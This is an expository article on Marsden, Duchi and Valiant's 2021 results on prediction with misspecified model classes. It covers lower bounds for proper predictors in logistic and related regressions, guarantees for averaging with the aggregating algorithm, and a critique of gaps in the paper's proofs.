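# Marsden, Duchi and Valiant on wrong models and improper learning

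## Predicting with a model that may be wrong

A forecaster who works with probability models usually picks a family of them and then uses the data to select one member, but real data seldom come from any member of the family. Marsden, Duchi and Valiant (2021), in *On Misspecification in Prediction Problems and Robustness via Improper Learning*, proved that a forecaster who must always predict with a single member can learn slowly, even when the family is only slightly wrong. They also proved that the forecaster can guarantee fast learning by predicting with a weighted average of members, whatever process generates the data.

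Marsden, Duchi and Valiant all worked at Stanford University. Their paper, *Misspecification in Prediction Problems and Robustness via Improper Learning*, appeared in April 2021 in the proceedings of the International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Statistics (AISTATS). Duchi (2025) lists it on his CV as an oral presentation and names Marsden among his former PhD students. The arXiv preprint has the same abstract, but its title begins with "On".

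### The prediction game

In each round of the game, the player sees an input x, a list of numbers that describes the case, and announces a probability distribution for the outcome y. The player then sees y and suffers a loss.

The main loss in the paper is log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the player gave to what happened. A player who announces a 0.8 chance of rain loses 0.22 if it rains and 1.61 if it stays dry. The loss is infinite if the player gave probability zero to what happened, so log loss penalizes overconfidence heavily.

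The model class is the benchmark for the player's performance. It is a family of distributions p_θ, one for each value of a parameter vector θ with d entries. A simple example is a class with two members and no input, where one member always assigns rain a probability of 0.5 and the other always assigns it 0.8.

Regret is the player's total loss over n rounds minus that of the best single member of the class in hindsight:

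$$\mathsf{Reg}_n=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ell_t(p_t)-\inf_{\theta}\ \sum_{t=1}^{n}\ell_t(p_\theta).$$

Here ℓ_t(p) is the loss that a predictor p suffers in round t, and p_t is the player's own prediction in that round.

Suppose it rains for three days and stays dry on the fourth. The 0.8 member loses 2.28 in total and the 0.5 member loses 2.77. A player who announces 0.5 twice and then 0.8 twice loses 3.22, so the regret is 0.94. This calculation doesn't assume that the weather follows a probability law.

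The other version of the game does require one. Here the examples (x, y) are independent draws from an unknown distribution P. The risk of a predictor is its expected loss on a new example, and its excess risk is that risk minus the risk of the best member of the class:

$$\mathsf{Risk}_P^{\Theta}(p)=\mathsf{Risk}_P(p)-\inf_{\theta\in\Theta}\mathsf{Risk}_P(p_\theta).$$

If it rains on 70% of days, the member that predicts 0.8 has risk 0.639 and the member that predicts 0.5 has risk 0.693. A player who settles on 0.5 therefore has an excess risk of 0.054.

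Regret and excess risk both subtract the loss of the best member of the model class, so they measure how fast the player approaches that loss. They don't include the loss itself, which is high when the class is poor. A player who may leave the class can do even better than its best member. For example, giving weight 1/3 to the member that predicts 0.5 and 2/3 to the one that predicts 0.8 yields 0.7, the true chance of rain, with risk 0.611 and an excess risk of −0.028.

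A bound on regret also gives a bound on excess risk. With log loss, if a player averages the distributions announced over n rounds, the resulting predictor has expected excess risk of at most about the regret bound divided by n. A regret bound of order d log n therefore gives an excess risk bound of order (d log n)/n.

### Three sets and a distance

Marsden and colleagues distinguish three sets of distributions that classical theory treats as one: the model class, against which they compare the player; a set Γ of distributions that the player may announce; and the set of distributions that may generate the data.

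Later log-loss theory uses the same division. *Misspecified Universal Learning* (Vituri and Feder, 2026) starts from a hypothesis class and a larger set of possible truths, and either leaves the predictor free or restricts it to mixtures of the hypothesis class. It covers cases ranging from data generated within the class to completely arbitrary sequences. Vituri and Feder find that with a free predictor, the best achievable worst-case regret is close to what it would be if the truth were in the class. The difficulty depends mainly on the size of the class, and much less on how many other truths are possible. This agrees with the 2021 result for averaging and suggests that the slow rates are related to restricting the predictor.

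A class can be slightly wrong or badly wrong, and the 2021 paper measures this by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

$$\|P-Q\|_{\mathrm{TV}}=\sup_A|P(A)-Q(A)|.$$

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. In the rain example, the truth, 0.7, is 0.1 from one member of the class and 0.2 from the other. The class is misspecified, meaning it does not contain the truth, and its distance from the truth is 0.1.

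The degree of misspecification, γ, is the largest distance allowed between the true distribution and the nearest member of the class. For example, if a dataset is contaminated so that 95% of records follow a member of the class and 5% come from some other population, the distance is at most 0.05. A member of the class fixes only the probabilities of y given x and leaves the distribution of x free, which gives a lot of room for constructing hard cases.

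With these pieces Marsden and colleagues define the minimax risk at variation distance γ. Write N_γ for the set of all distributions within γ of some member of the class. Then

$$\mathfrak{M}_n(\Theta,\Gamma,\gamma)=\inf_{\hat p\,\in\,\Gamma}\ \sup_{P\,\in\,N_\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathsf{Risk}_P^{\Theta}(\hat p)\bigr].$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. A procedure turns n examples into a distribution in Γ, and its excess risk is averaged over the possible samples. The procedure's worst-case risk is the largest value of this average over the possible true distributions in N_γ. The minimax risk is the smallest worst-case risk over all procedures.

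At γ = 0 the definition covers only true distributions inside the class, and at γ = 1 it covers every distribution. Raising γ only adds possible true distributions, so it can never lower the minimax risk, and enlarging Γ only gives the player more options, so it can never raise that risk. The size of these two effects was unclear.

### Proper and improper predictors

A proper predictor takes every prediction from a single member of the model class. An improper predictor may announce distributions outside the class, such as an average of members. (The term has no connection with "proper scoring rules", a name for losses that reward honest forecasts.)

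Logistic regression, the standard model for outcomes with two values, shows the difference. It gives the outcome y = 1 the probability 1/(1 + exp(−θᵀx)). With a single input, θ = 0 gives a flat line at 0.5, and θ = 4 gives a steep curve from near 0 to near 1. Their equal-weight average rises but stays between 0.25 and 0.75, which no logistic curve does. For example, the average is 0.741 at x = 1 and 0.750 at x = 2. The only logistic curve that equals 0.741 at x = 1 has θ ≈ 1.05, and it gives 0.891 at x = 2.

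The losses differ accordingly. If the unlikely outcome occurs at x = 2, the steep curve loses 8.0 and the average 1.4.

At any one input, some member of the class gives the same probability as the average, but the matching member can differ from input to input. Foster, Kale and colleagues (2018) build this dependence on the input into their definition in *Logistic Regression*. A learner is proper if it fixes its parameters before it sees the input, while an improper learner may use the input in any way. Di Gennaro, Chakraborty and Zhivotovskiy (2026) note in *Efficient Logistic Regression with Mixture of Sigmoids* that an average over all parameter vectors is generally not itself a member of the class.

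### Fast and slow rates

When the class contains the truth, maximum likelihood (choosing the member that gives the observed data the highest probability) has excess risk of order d/n. For convex losses in general, with bounded slope and bounded parameters, the worst-case rate is 1/√n. With d = 10 and constants ignored, an excess risk of 0.001 requires 10,000 examples at the d/n rate and a million at the 1/√n rate.

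Misspecification can increase a proper predictor's excess risk without changing the rate at which it falls. Mourtada and Gaïffas (2019), in *An improper estimator with optimal excess risk in misspecified density estimation*, studied a simple case in which the class consists of bell curves with variance 1 and an unknown mean, but the data have variance v. Predicting with the bell curve centred on the sample mean then has excess risk v/(2n), and no proper predictor has a better worst case. If v is 25, the excess risk is 25 times that of the well-specified case, although it still falls like 1/n. An improper predictor avoids this increase by keeping the sample mean as its centre and widening the variance from 1 to 1 + 1/n. Its excess risk is ½ log(1 + 1/n), roughly 1/(2n), for every true distribution with finite variance.

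In logistic regression the damage can go further and reach the rate itself.

### From logistic regression to a general bound

Let B be the largest allowed length of the parameter vector, and R the largest length of an input. By 2012, gradient methods for proper logistic regression with R = 1 were guaranteed to have excess risk of order B/√n, and a second-order method was guaranteed roughly d·e^B/n. The second bound falls faster in n but grows exponentially in B. In 2012, McMahan and Streeter conjectured that regret could grow logarithmically in n with only a polynomial factor in B.

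Hazan, Koren and Levy (2014), in *Logistic Regression*, proved that it cannot, at least for proper predictors. With two or more parameters, every proper method has a worst-case excess risk of at least order √(B/n) when n is at most of order e^B. If B = 20 and we again ignore constants, that limit is about 485 million examples, so the slow rate applies for most purposes. With one parameter, the rate is n^(−2/3), between the slow and fast rates, and they found an algorithm that matches it.

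Marsden, Duchi and Valiant turn learning into the problem of telling two coins apart. They built two data sources on the same three inputs. The sources differ slightly in the odds between two of those inputs, and a parameter vector that does well on one source does badly on the other. A method that did well on both would therefore reveal which source the examples came from, and there is a minimum number of examples needed to tell the sources apart. Guaranteeing an excess risk of ε on both sources takes at least on the order of B/ε² examples.

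In 2018, Foster and colleagues got around the 2014 bound, which covers only proper predictors, by using Vovk's aggregating algorithm. The algorithm averages all members of the class, giving more weight to those with smaller past losses. Its regret is of order d log(Bn), so log B replaces the factor e^B in the older fast guarantee. They also pointed out that Kakade and Ng's 2005 analysis of Bayesian model averaging already implies the same bound for two outcomes, though nobody had presented it as a way around the 2014 bound.

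The 2018 algorithm is slow. Di Gennaro and colleagues put its worst-case running time at order B¹⁸n³⁷, and that of their own version, which has regret of the same order, at about B³n⁵. Instead of averaging over the whole class, Mourtada and Gaïffas solve two logistic regressions for each prediction, one for each label the new example might have. This improper method has excess risk of order (d + B²R²)/n.

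Both the lower bound and the guarantee for averaging were therefore known for logistic regression before 2021. Marsden and colleagues credit the guarantee to earlier work and claim their lower bounds as new. The 2014 result sets no limit on how far the truth may lie from the class, which amounts to γ = 1, while the 2021 theorem applies to every γ above zero. The theorem also covers many models, including logistic, geometric and Poisson regression, through a single quantity called the linearity constant. This constant is large when a loss can be steep yet almost straight.

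According to the abstract, the regret of a proper predictor grows at least like √(γn), compared with d log n for averaging. Because of the square root, reducing γ from 1 to 0.01 lowers the bound only tenfold, so even small errors in the model can add substantial regret. The abstract states this more broadly than the theorem does. For logistic regression, the slow rate lasts only until n becomes exponential in RB, and linear regression with log loss keeps a 1/n rate throughout.

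These are worst cases over both the inputs and the outcomes, which limits what we can infer from them about ordinary data. Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada (2024), in *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression*, studied maximum likelihood for roughly Gaussian inputs and let the outcomes depend on the inputs in any way. Once n is somewhat larger than Bd, the excess risk is of order d/n, up to logarithmic factors in B and a term for the desired confidence. So a wrong model makes a proper predictor's excess risk fall slowly only if the inputs are also badly behaved. If the inputs are assumed only to be bounded, the 2014 limit still holds for every proper estimator.

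## Proofs that predicting from inside the model class is costly

The main lower bound of Marsden and colleagues, their Theorem 1, covers losses that depend on the parameters and the input only through the score t = θᵀx. In logistic regression the score is the log-odds that the model gives to y = 1. The loss ℓ(t, y) must also be convex and twice differentiable in t. Inputs have length at most R and parameter vectors have length at most B, so every score lies between −RB and RB. If the player must be proper, so that Γ is the model class itself, then the minimax risk satisfies

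$$\mathfrak{M}_n\ \ge\ \frac{\mathsf{Lin}}{4\sqrt n}.$$

Lin is the linearity constant. Its exact definition is awkward, but up to a constant factor it is roughly

$$\mathsf{Lin}\ \approx\ \sup_{t,\,y}\ \min\left\{\sqrt{\gamma}\,RB\,|\ell'|,\ \frac{(\ell')^2}{\ell''\sqrt n}\right\}.$$

Here ℓ′ and ℓ″ are the slope and curvature of the loss in t, and the supremum corresponds to the score and outcome that are worst for the player. The linearity constant Lin can depend on n, despite its name. If the curvature term is smaller, Lin shrinks like 1/√n and the whole bound shrinks like 1/n.

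### Steep but nearly straight losses

In logistic regression, the log loss for the outcome y = −1 is log(1 + eᵗ), and its slope divided by its curvature is 1 + eᵗ. At t = 1, the model gives the wrong outcome a probability of 0.73, and the ratio is 3.7. At t = 10, that probability is 0.99995 and the ratio is about 22,000, because the slope is close to its upper limit of 1 while the curvature is almost 0. When a confident prediction turns out right, the slope and curvature are both tiny and the ratio is close to 1.

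Straightness matters because the best parameters balance examples that pull the score up against examples that pull it down. With n examples, the sampling error in this balance is about |ℓ′|/√n. If the loss is curved, this error shifts the apparent minimum by about |ℓ′|/(ℓ″√n) and adds about |ℓ′|²/(ℓ″n) of excess risk, which is a fast rate. If the loss is nearly straight, the apparent minimum can move to the edge of the allowed parameters. This shifts the score by up to order RB and adds about |ℓ′|RB/√n of excess risk. For γ = 1, the theorem's bound is roughly the smaller of these two excess risks.

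### Two sources with opposite best parameters

The proof uses three inputs and two data sources, as Hazan and colleagues did in 2014. A two-dimensional version with RB ≈ 20 has R = √2, B = 14.1, and the inputs (0.1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). About 98% of examples have the input (0.1, 0) and the outcome 1. The rest have one of the other two inputs and the outcome −1.

If the rare examples split evenly between (1, 1) and (1, −1), the best parameter vector is about (13.3, 0). It gives y = 1 a probability of 0.79 at the common input. Its score at the rare inputs is 13.3, so it always gives the wrong label a probability near 1 there. Lowering θ₁ would reduce those losses but increase the losses on the common examples by just as much. θ₂ has no effect at the common input, so only the rare examples carry information about it.

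Now suppose the split is slightly uneven. One source sends a share (1 + ε)/2 of the rare examples to (1, 1), and the other sends the same share to (1, −1). If (1, 1) is more frequent, the best θ₂ is negative, because that lowers the score at (1, 1), where errors are more common. The loss is so nearly linear at these scores that even a small ε moves the best θ₂ far from zero. With θ₁ at 13.3, θ₂ can go to −4.7 before the vector reaches the maximum length B. For the source that favours (1, −1), the best θ₂ is +4.7 instead.

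In general, let q be the share of rare examples and δ the distance by which their scores can move, here 4.7. Lemma 9 in the paper shows that every parameter vector has excess risk of at least

$$\tfrac12\,q\,|\ell'(t,y)|\,\delta\,\varepsilon$$

on at least one of the sources. Consider a vector whose loss at (1, 1) is at least its loss at (1, −1). On the source that favours (1, 1), it does no better than the best vector for an even split, and a negative θ₂ would have done better than that. The same argument with the inputs exchanged covers every other vector.

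Lemma 9 also bounds the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the sources, which measures how quickly examples reveal which source they come from. The proof then applies Le Cam's method, a standard way of turning a learning problem into a test between two hypotheses. It limits how well any player can do on both sources: the larger of the two expected excess risks is at least

$$\text{separation}\times\left(1-\sqrt{\tfrac n2\,D_{\mathrm{kl}}}\right),$$

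where the separation is the guaranteed excess risk from Lemma 9.

The proof therefore sets ε to order 1/√(nq), about the largest tilt that n examples cannot reliably detect. With 100,000 examples, about 2,000 fall on the rare inputs. If ε = 0.011, the expected number at (1, 1) differs between the sources by about 22, while chance moves the split by about 23 in either direction, so the player has little basis for choosing the sign of θ₂.

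The exact linearity constant includes q\*, the largest value of q for which the pulls on the score can balance, but the simplified formula omits it. In logistic regression, q\* is of order 1/RB, so the slow bound is of order √(RB/n) rather than the RB/√n that the simplified formula gives.

The printed proof does not establish the theorem's constant of 1/4. Marsden and colleagues bound the divergence between the two sources, qε log((1 + ε)/(1 − ε)), above by qε², but it is at least 2qε² because the logarithm is at least 2ε. Even with their bound, the steps give only 1/(4√2). A slightly smaller ε repairs the argument, leaving a constant of about 1/9 on the slow term and the same rate.

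The proof also uses two perpendicular directions, so it needs at least two parameters. This condition is missing from the theorem's statement, but it matters because Hazan and colleagues' proper method for one parameter reaches the faster rate of n^(−2/3).

### From a badly wrong model to a slightly wrong one

The two sources may lie far from the model class. Lemma 10 brings them within distance γ by mixing each one with examples that fit the class perfectly and carry no information about θ. These examples make up a share 1 − γ of the data and have the input x = 0, where the score is zero for every θ. Every logistic model in the class therefore predicts 0.5 there, and the outcomes are drawn with that probability. The mixture is allowed because the class does not restrict the distribution of inputs.

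About γn informative examples remain. The player's excess risk on that part of the data is of order 1/√(γn), and that part has weight γ, so the overall excess risk is of order

$$\gamma\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{\gamma n}}=\sqrt{\frac{\gamma}{n}}.$$

With a million examples and γ = 0.01, for instance, only 10,000 are informative. Ignoring other constants, the excess risk is 0.01 on the informative part and 0.0001 overall.

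The model in this hard case is badly wrong on a small share of the data, rather than slightly wrong everywhere, and the rest of the data doesn't help the player. A real dataset with 1% contamination is usually different, because the clean 99% also constrains the parameters. Theorem 1 shows that a small γ alone can't guarantee a fast rate, but not that 1% contamination usually causes a slow one.

The proof also needs enough informative examples. Because ε can't exceed about 0.6, nγq\* must be at least about 1.5. The theorem's statement omits this condition. With RB = 20, q\* is about 1/50, so n must be at least about 75 when γ = 1 and 7,500 when γ = 0.01. For smaller samples, the same construction instead gives a bound of order γ for logistic regression.

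### Four regression models

Marsden and colleagues work out the bound for log loss in four common models. In the table, M is the largest outcome (for linear regression, the range of outcomes), c is a positive constant that may differ between rows, and the bounds omit constant factors. The bounds in the first three rows require RB to be at least 1 or 2, and those for the two count models also require M to be at least 3.

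| Model | Loss at score t | Lower bound for proper predictors |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(1 + exp(−yt)) | smaller of √(γRB/n) and exp(2RB/5)/n |
| Geometric | (y + 1) log(1 + eᵗ) − t | M times the smaller of √(γRB/n) and exp(cRB)/n |
| Poisson | eᵗ − yt | smaller of M√(γRB/n) and M² exp(cRB)/n |
| Linear | (t − y)²/2 | smaller of max(R²B², RBM)√(γ/n) and max(R²B², M²)/n |

For logistic regression, RB determines how large n must be before the slow term stops dominating the bound. If RB = 1, a proper predictor's probabilities all lie between 0.27 and 0.73, so it can't be confidently wrong. The bound falls like 1/n once n exceeds 1/γ. But RB can easily grow with the number of features. With 20 features that are each 1 or −1, and 20 coefficients of size 1, the feature and coefficient vectors both have length √20, so RB is 20.

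The two logistic terms cross at n = exp(4RB/5)/(γRB). With γ = 1, this is about 300 examples for RB = 10, about 440,000 for RB = 20 and about 2 trillion for RB = 40. Reducing γ to 0.01 makes each of these sample sizes 100 times larger.

These crossings are only a guide, because the derivation uses convenient values of t and δ. For RB = 20 and γ = 1, putting t = 14 and δ = 2 into the exact linearity constant extends the 1/√n decline to about 65 million examples, at a level about 2.4 times lower. Mourtada and Gaïffas give a guarantee for proper methods that is the smaller of RB/√n and d·exp(RB)/n, up to constants. With d = 2 and RB = 20, this guarantee falls as 1/n only after about 2 × 10¹⁵ examples. Between the two bounds is a wide range of sample sizes in which the best proper rate is unclear.

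Estimating d parameters adds an error of order d/n even when the model is right. Ignoring constants, the slow term is larger than this error only when n exceeds d²/(γRB). With 100 parameters, RB = 20 and γ = 0.01, that threshold is 50,000 examples, and in smaller samples the error from estimating the parameters is larger.

The lower bound on excess risk also gives a lower bound on regret, because excess risk is at most regret divided by n. When the loss is convex in the score, a player can average the parameter vectors from all n rounds instead of the distributions, and so remain proper. A proper player's regret in logistic regression must therefore be at least of the order of the smaller of √(γRBn) and exp(2RB/5). This supports the √(γn) in the abstract of Marsden and colleagues until the two terms are equal, after which the lower bound stops growing with n.

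Geometric regression, which models the number of failures before a success, and Poisson regression, which models counts, behave much like logistic regression. The hard case occurs when the model gives high probability to a count near zero but the actual count is large. For example, the Poisson loss at t = −10 and y = 5 has a slope of almost −5 and a curvature of 0.000045. Both printed derivations give t the wrong sign, but the steps work once the sign is reversed.

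Linear regression avoids the slow rate because its loss has curvature 1 at every score. The ratio of slope to curvature is therefore the size of the prediction error, which is at most RB plus the largest absolute outcome. Misspecification can still raise the risk. For example, if RB and M are both 20, the lower bound is of order 400/n.

Marsden and colleagues say that stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters after each example, matches this bound because the loss is strongly convex. The loss is strongly convex as a function of the score, but as a function of θ, the loss on one example is flat in every direction perpendicular to x, so their argument needs inputs that vary in all directions. Without that assumption, second-order methods still guarantee a 1/n rate up to a logarithmic factor, with an extra factor of d.

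### What the inputs must look like

The proof depends heavily on an adversary choosing the inputs. In the example above, the common input (0.1, 0) is the only one where the best model's prediction is uncertain, and it carries no information about θ₂.

Chardon and colleagues rule out this arrangement in their fast guarantee for maximum likelihood. They scale the inputs to have unit variance in every direction, and require that the inputs have light tails and that not too many have scores near zero. They also introduce a "two-dimensional margin" condition, which requires enough inputs for which the best model gives both labels similar probabilities, and requires these inputs to vary in every other direction. They show that, under their other assumptions, this condition is necessary, up to logarithmic factors, for maximum likelihood to do as well as it does with Gaussian inputs.

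Gaussian inputs satisfy the condition, but light tails are not enough, since ordinary binary features can violate it. If each feature is independently 1 or −1 with equal probability and the best model uses only one of them, every score is B or −B, so for large B the predicted probabilities are never near 1/2. For other directions of the best parameter vector, Chardon and colleagues find nearly Gaussian behaviour for B up to order √d. A dataset can therefore have difficult inputs without an adversary, although Theorem 1 does not establish how often this happens.

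Misspecification can also increase the excess risk of maximum likelihood when inputs are Gaussian, though the increase is much smaller. Up to constants and logarithmic factors in B, the 99th percentile of the excess risk is (d + log 100)/n when the model is right and can be (d + B log 100)/n when it is wrong. With d = 50 and B = 20, these expressions are about 55/n and 142/n.

### Other scoring rules

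A bounded loss might seem safer than log loss, which is unbounded. Marsden and colleagues consider three bounded losses. If p is the probability that the player gave to the outcome that happened, the squared loss is (1 − p)²/2 and the Hellinger loss is (1 − √p)². The third, the quadratic score, also counts the squared probabilities of the outcomes that did not happen.

A bounded loss must level off as predictions become more wrong, so its graph has an inflection point where the curvature is zero but the slope is not. Proposition 2 states that if such a point exists at a score of size at most RB/2, and no score is best for every outcome, a proper predictor's worst-case excess risk falls no faster than n^(−3/4) for any γ above zero. Within a distance δ of the inflection point, the curvature is at most of order δ. The terms in the linearity constant are then of order δ and 1/(δ√n), which both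 equal n^(−1/4) when δ = n^(−1/4). Dividing this value by √n gives n^(−3/4).

At n = 10,000, this is 0.001, compared with 0.0001 for a 1/n rate. The slow rate persists however large n gets, whereas the slow phase for log loss eventually ends. In Corollary 3, Marsden and colleagues claim the same bound for all four regression models with any of the three losses, so even linear regression loses its 1/n rate. They omit a formal proof because they consider the verification tedious.

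The corollary is missing a condition on RB. In logistic regression with squared loss, the inflection point is at p = 1/3, or a score of about −0.69. If RB is below 0.69, no prediction reaches that point, so the loss is convex over the whole range.

A more serious gap is that Theorem 1 assumes a convex loss, while Proposition 2 applies it to losses that are not convex. Lemma 9 uses convexity to ensure that the parameters that balance the pulls are also the best ones. Without convexity they may not be, as an example shows for logistic regression with squared loss and RB = 20, as before. Two thirds of the examples have the input (1, 0) and the outcome −1, and one sixth each have the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) and the outcome 1. Lemma 9 prescribes this arrangement at the inflection point. The balancing vector, (−0.69, 0), predicts 1/3 for all three inputs and has risk 0.111. The vector (−5, 10)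 has a lower risk, 0.083, because it is wrong only on the input (1, −1), which makes up one sixth of the examples.

The gap doesn't help the proper predictor in this example, because the vector (−5, −10) has the same risk and predicts badly on (1, 1) instead. Tilting the data slightly towards one of these inputs makes one vector better than the other, and Le Cam's method then gives a lower bound of order √(γ/n), which is larger than n^(−3/4). The corollary's conclusion is therefore correct here but understates how badly a proper predictor can do. The other combinations of model and loss still need a written proof.

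## Proofs that averaging over the class removes the cost

A player who may leave the model class can average its members with the aggregating algorithm. For a class of N models it works as follows:

1. Give every model a weight of 1/N.
2. When an input arrives, announce the weighted average of the models' distributions.
3. When the outcome arrives, multiply each model's weight by exp(−η × its loss) and rescale the weights so that they sum to 1.
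4. Go back to step 2.

The positive number η depends on the loss. For log loss, η = 1 and exp(−loss) is the probability that the model gave to the outcome. Step 3 is then Bayes' rule, although the guarantee below holds even if none of the models is true.

Suppose one model always gives "yes" a probability of 0.8, another always gives it 0.3, and the outcomes are yes, yes, no.

| Round | Weight of the 0.8 model | Announced chance of yes | Outcome | Loss |
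|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 | yes | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.66 | yes | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.74 | no | 1.34 |

The average loses 2.35 in total. The 0.8 model loses 2.06 and the 0.3 model 2.76, so the regret is 0.29.

Log loss allows a quicker way to compute this total. The 0.8 model gave the whole sequence a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128, and the other model gave it 0.063. The mean of these probabilities is 0.0955, and minus its logarithm is 2.35. The mean is at least half the larger probability, so the algorithm's total loss can never exceed the better model's by more than log 2, or 0.69.

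### Why the regret stays bounded

The same argument works for N models and other losses. Let W_t be the sum of exp(−η × total loss after t rounds) over all the models, so that W_0 = N. If w_{i,t} is the weight of model i in round t and p̄_t is the announced average, then

$$\frac{W_t}{W_{t-1}}=\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_{i,t}\,e^{-\eta\,\ell_t(p_i)}\ \le\ e^{-\eta\,\ell_t(\bar p_t)}.$$

The equality follows from the definition of the weights, and the inequality is a property of the loss. Multiplying over all rounds shows that W_n/N is at most exp(−η × the algorithm's total loss). But W_n is at least exp(−η × the best model's total loss), because that model is one of the terms in the sum. Taking logarithms gives

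$$\text{algorithm's loss}\ \le\ \text{best model's loss}+\frac{\log N}{\eta}.$$

The extra term doesn't depend on n, the number of rounds. With 1,000 models and log loss, it is 6.9.

A loss is mixable if, for some η, every weighted set of predictions has a single prediction that satisfies the inequality for all outcomes. Marsden and colleagues use a simpler sufficient condition, that exp(−ηL) is concave in the announced distribution. The weighted average of the predictions then satisfies the inequality. They show that η can be 1 for log loss and squared loss, 3 for Hellinger loss and 1/2 for the quadratic score. Averaging therefore also works for the bounded losses, for which proper predictors can do no better than n^(−3/4).

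Mixability depends on how the loss curves as a function of the announced probability p, while the slow rate for proper predictors comes from the shape of the loss as a function of the score t. For −log p, the second derivative in p divided by the square of the first is 1 everywhere. For the outcome −1 in logistic regression, the same ratio taken in t is e^(−t), or about 2 × 10⁻⁹ at t = 20. Older second-order methods relied on the ratio in t, so their guarantees contain the factor e^B.

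The hard case for proper predictors shows how much averaging can help. With RB ≈ 20, the vectors (13.3, −4.7) and (13.3, 4.7) fit the common examples equally well. On the rare input (1, 1), where the outcome is −1, the first vector has a loss of 8.6 and the second 18.0. On (1, −1), these losses are swapped. Averaging the two vectors' predicted distributions with equal weight gives a loss of 9.3 on both inputs, only log 2 more than the better vector's loss on each. Averaging the parameters instead gives (13.3, 0), which has a loss of 13.3 on both.

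The algorithm's weights heavily favor one of these vectors once the counts of the two rare inputs differ by more than a few examples. But when the split is nearly even, the favored vector usually changes during the game. The final predictor averages the distributions from all n rounds, so it usually includes both vectors.

### From N models to a continuous class

For a class with continuous parameters, the sum over models becomes an integral, and the algorithm initially spreads its weight evenly over the parameter region. No single model then has positive weight, so the proof uses models close to the best one.

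Shrink the whole parameter region towards the best vector by a factor s. The small copy has a share s^d of the original volume, and each of its members gives scores within 2sRB of the best member's. If the slope of the loss in the score is at most Lip, each member of the copy loses at most 2sRB·Lip·n more than the best member over n rounds. The argument for N models then gives

$$\mathsf{Reg}_n\ \le\ \frac d\eta\log\frac1s+2sRB\,\mathsf{Lip}\,n .$$

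Setting s = d/(RB·Lip·n) makes the bound (d/η) log(RB·Lip·n/d) + 2d, provided that s is below 1.

Corollary 4 of Marsden and colleagues is a rounded version of this bound, but as printed it is missing RB:

$$\mathsf{Reg}_n\ \le\ \frac{5d}{\eta}\,\log\!\left(\frac{\mathsf{Lip}\;n}{d}+e\right).$$

Marsden, Duchi and Valiant cite Theorem 1 of Foster and colleagues, which has BRn inside the logarithm. In logistic regression Lip is at most 1, so the printed corollary's bound doesn't depend on B. This cannot be right for very large B, because Foster and colleagues also prove that with R = 1 every predictor, proper or not, has a worst-case regret of at least order d log(B/(√d log n)). The corrected corollary has RB·Lip·n/d inside the logarithm.

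The other regression models differ mainly in Lip. In Poisson regression the slope can reach e^(RB), but only its logarithm, RB, enters the bound, so the regret is of order d(RB + log n) when the outcomes are not too large. Averaging can also help in linear regression, even though proper predictors already have a 1/n rate there. If scores and outcomes can both reach 100, the proper lower bound is 10,000/n, ignoring constants. With d = 10 and n = 100,000, the derivation above guarantees about 210/n for averaging.

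These guarantees for excess risk hold on average over possible samples, so the excess risk can be larger on an unlucky sample. Foster and colleagues needed a modified algorithm to get a similar bound that holds with high probability. In logistic regression, the modified algorithm's excess risk is of order d log(Bn) log(1/δ)/n, plus smaller terms, where δ is the allowed chance of failure.

### Comparing the two bounds

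For logistic regression with RB = 20, d = 10 and n = 100,000, the corrected corollary limits the excess risk of averaging to about 0.006 (the printed version would give 0.005). The lower bound for proper predictors is of order √(γRB/n), with an unknown constant. If that constant is 1, the bound is 0.014 for γ = 1, and averaging has a smaller worst-case excess risk than any proper predictor.

For γ = 0.01, the lower bound for proper learners is 0.0014. This is below the guarantee for averaging, so the two bounds don't show which method is better. With the same constants, the lower bound exceeds the guarantee again at about three million examples.

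The constants the proofs support make the comparison less clear. The direct derivation improves the guarantee for averaging to 0.0014. But with the repaired constant of 1/9 and the exact linearity constant, the lower bound for proper predictors is only about 0.0002, even for γ = 1. With these figures, the proofs show a gap between the methods only at tens of millions of examples. Proper predictors may do worse than averaging with far fewer examples, but the two theorems don't establish that.

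### A limit for every predictor

Theorem 5 of Marsden and colleagues shows that no other method can improve much on averaging. It covers log loss and generalized linear models, a family that includes logistic, Poisson and linear regression. If each entry of the input is independently 1 or −1 with equal probability and n is large enough, every predictor has a worst-case excess risk of at least order d/n. This holds even if the true distribution is in the class and the predictor may output any distribution.

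For d ≥ 8, the proof places at least e^(d/4) parameter vectors on a small sphere around zero, with a radius of order √(d/n). At that distance, n examples are too few to identify the right vector reliably. Choosing a wrong one increases the loss by about the square of the radius, d/n. Because the true model lies in the class, the lower bound applies at every γ.

This leaves a gap of log n between the lower bound and the guarantee for averaging. The logarithm is unavoidable for regret, since Vituri and Feder recount the classical result that the best possible regret in smooth models is about (d/2) log n, even when the class contains the truth. The excess risk on the next example alone can be about d/(2n), and adding up d/(2t) over rounds t gives (d/2) log n. The guarantee for averaging has an extra log n because a predictor that averages all n rounds includes the poor early predictions.

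### Where the average ends up

Under ordinary conditions, the algorithm does very little averaging once the sample is large. Theorem 6 of Marsden and colleagues assumes independent draws from a fixed distribution, a smooth loss, and a unique best parameter vector inside the allowed region, with positive curvature of the risk around it. The weights then approach a normal distribution centred on the vector that fits the sample best, with a width that shrinks like 1/√n. (The theorem's covariance is correct for η = 1 but should be divided by η for other values.) By Corollary 7, the algorithm's prediction at each input converges to that of the best-fitting member of the class.

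This is consistent with the slow rate for proper predictors because Theorem 6 holds the true distribution fixed as n grows, while the lower bound uses a new worst case for each n. In the hard case with RB ≈ 20 and 100,000 examples, the best vector also lies on the edge of the allowed region, a case Theorem 6 excludes.

Converging to a single member of the class can still leave a large loss. Suppose the class consists of the bell curves N(θ, 1), with centre θ and variance 1, and half the data come from N(−3, 1) and half from N(3, 1). An even mixture of those two curves has a log loss of about 2.1 per observation. The best single member is N(0, 1), although hardly any data fall near its centre, and its loss is 5.9.

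The aggregating algorithm could predict with the even mixture, but its loss ends near 5.9 per observation. It weights each member by its own total loss, and N(3, 1) loses 10.4 per observation because it predicts half the data very badly, so the weights concentrate around θ = 0. The algorithm still has almost no regret here, because its guarantee is only relative to the best single member. To get a guarantee relative to mixtures, an analyst would have to put the mixtures themselves into the model class.

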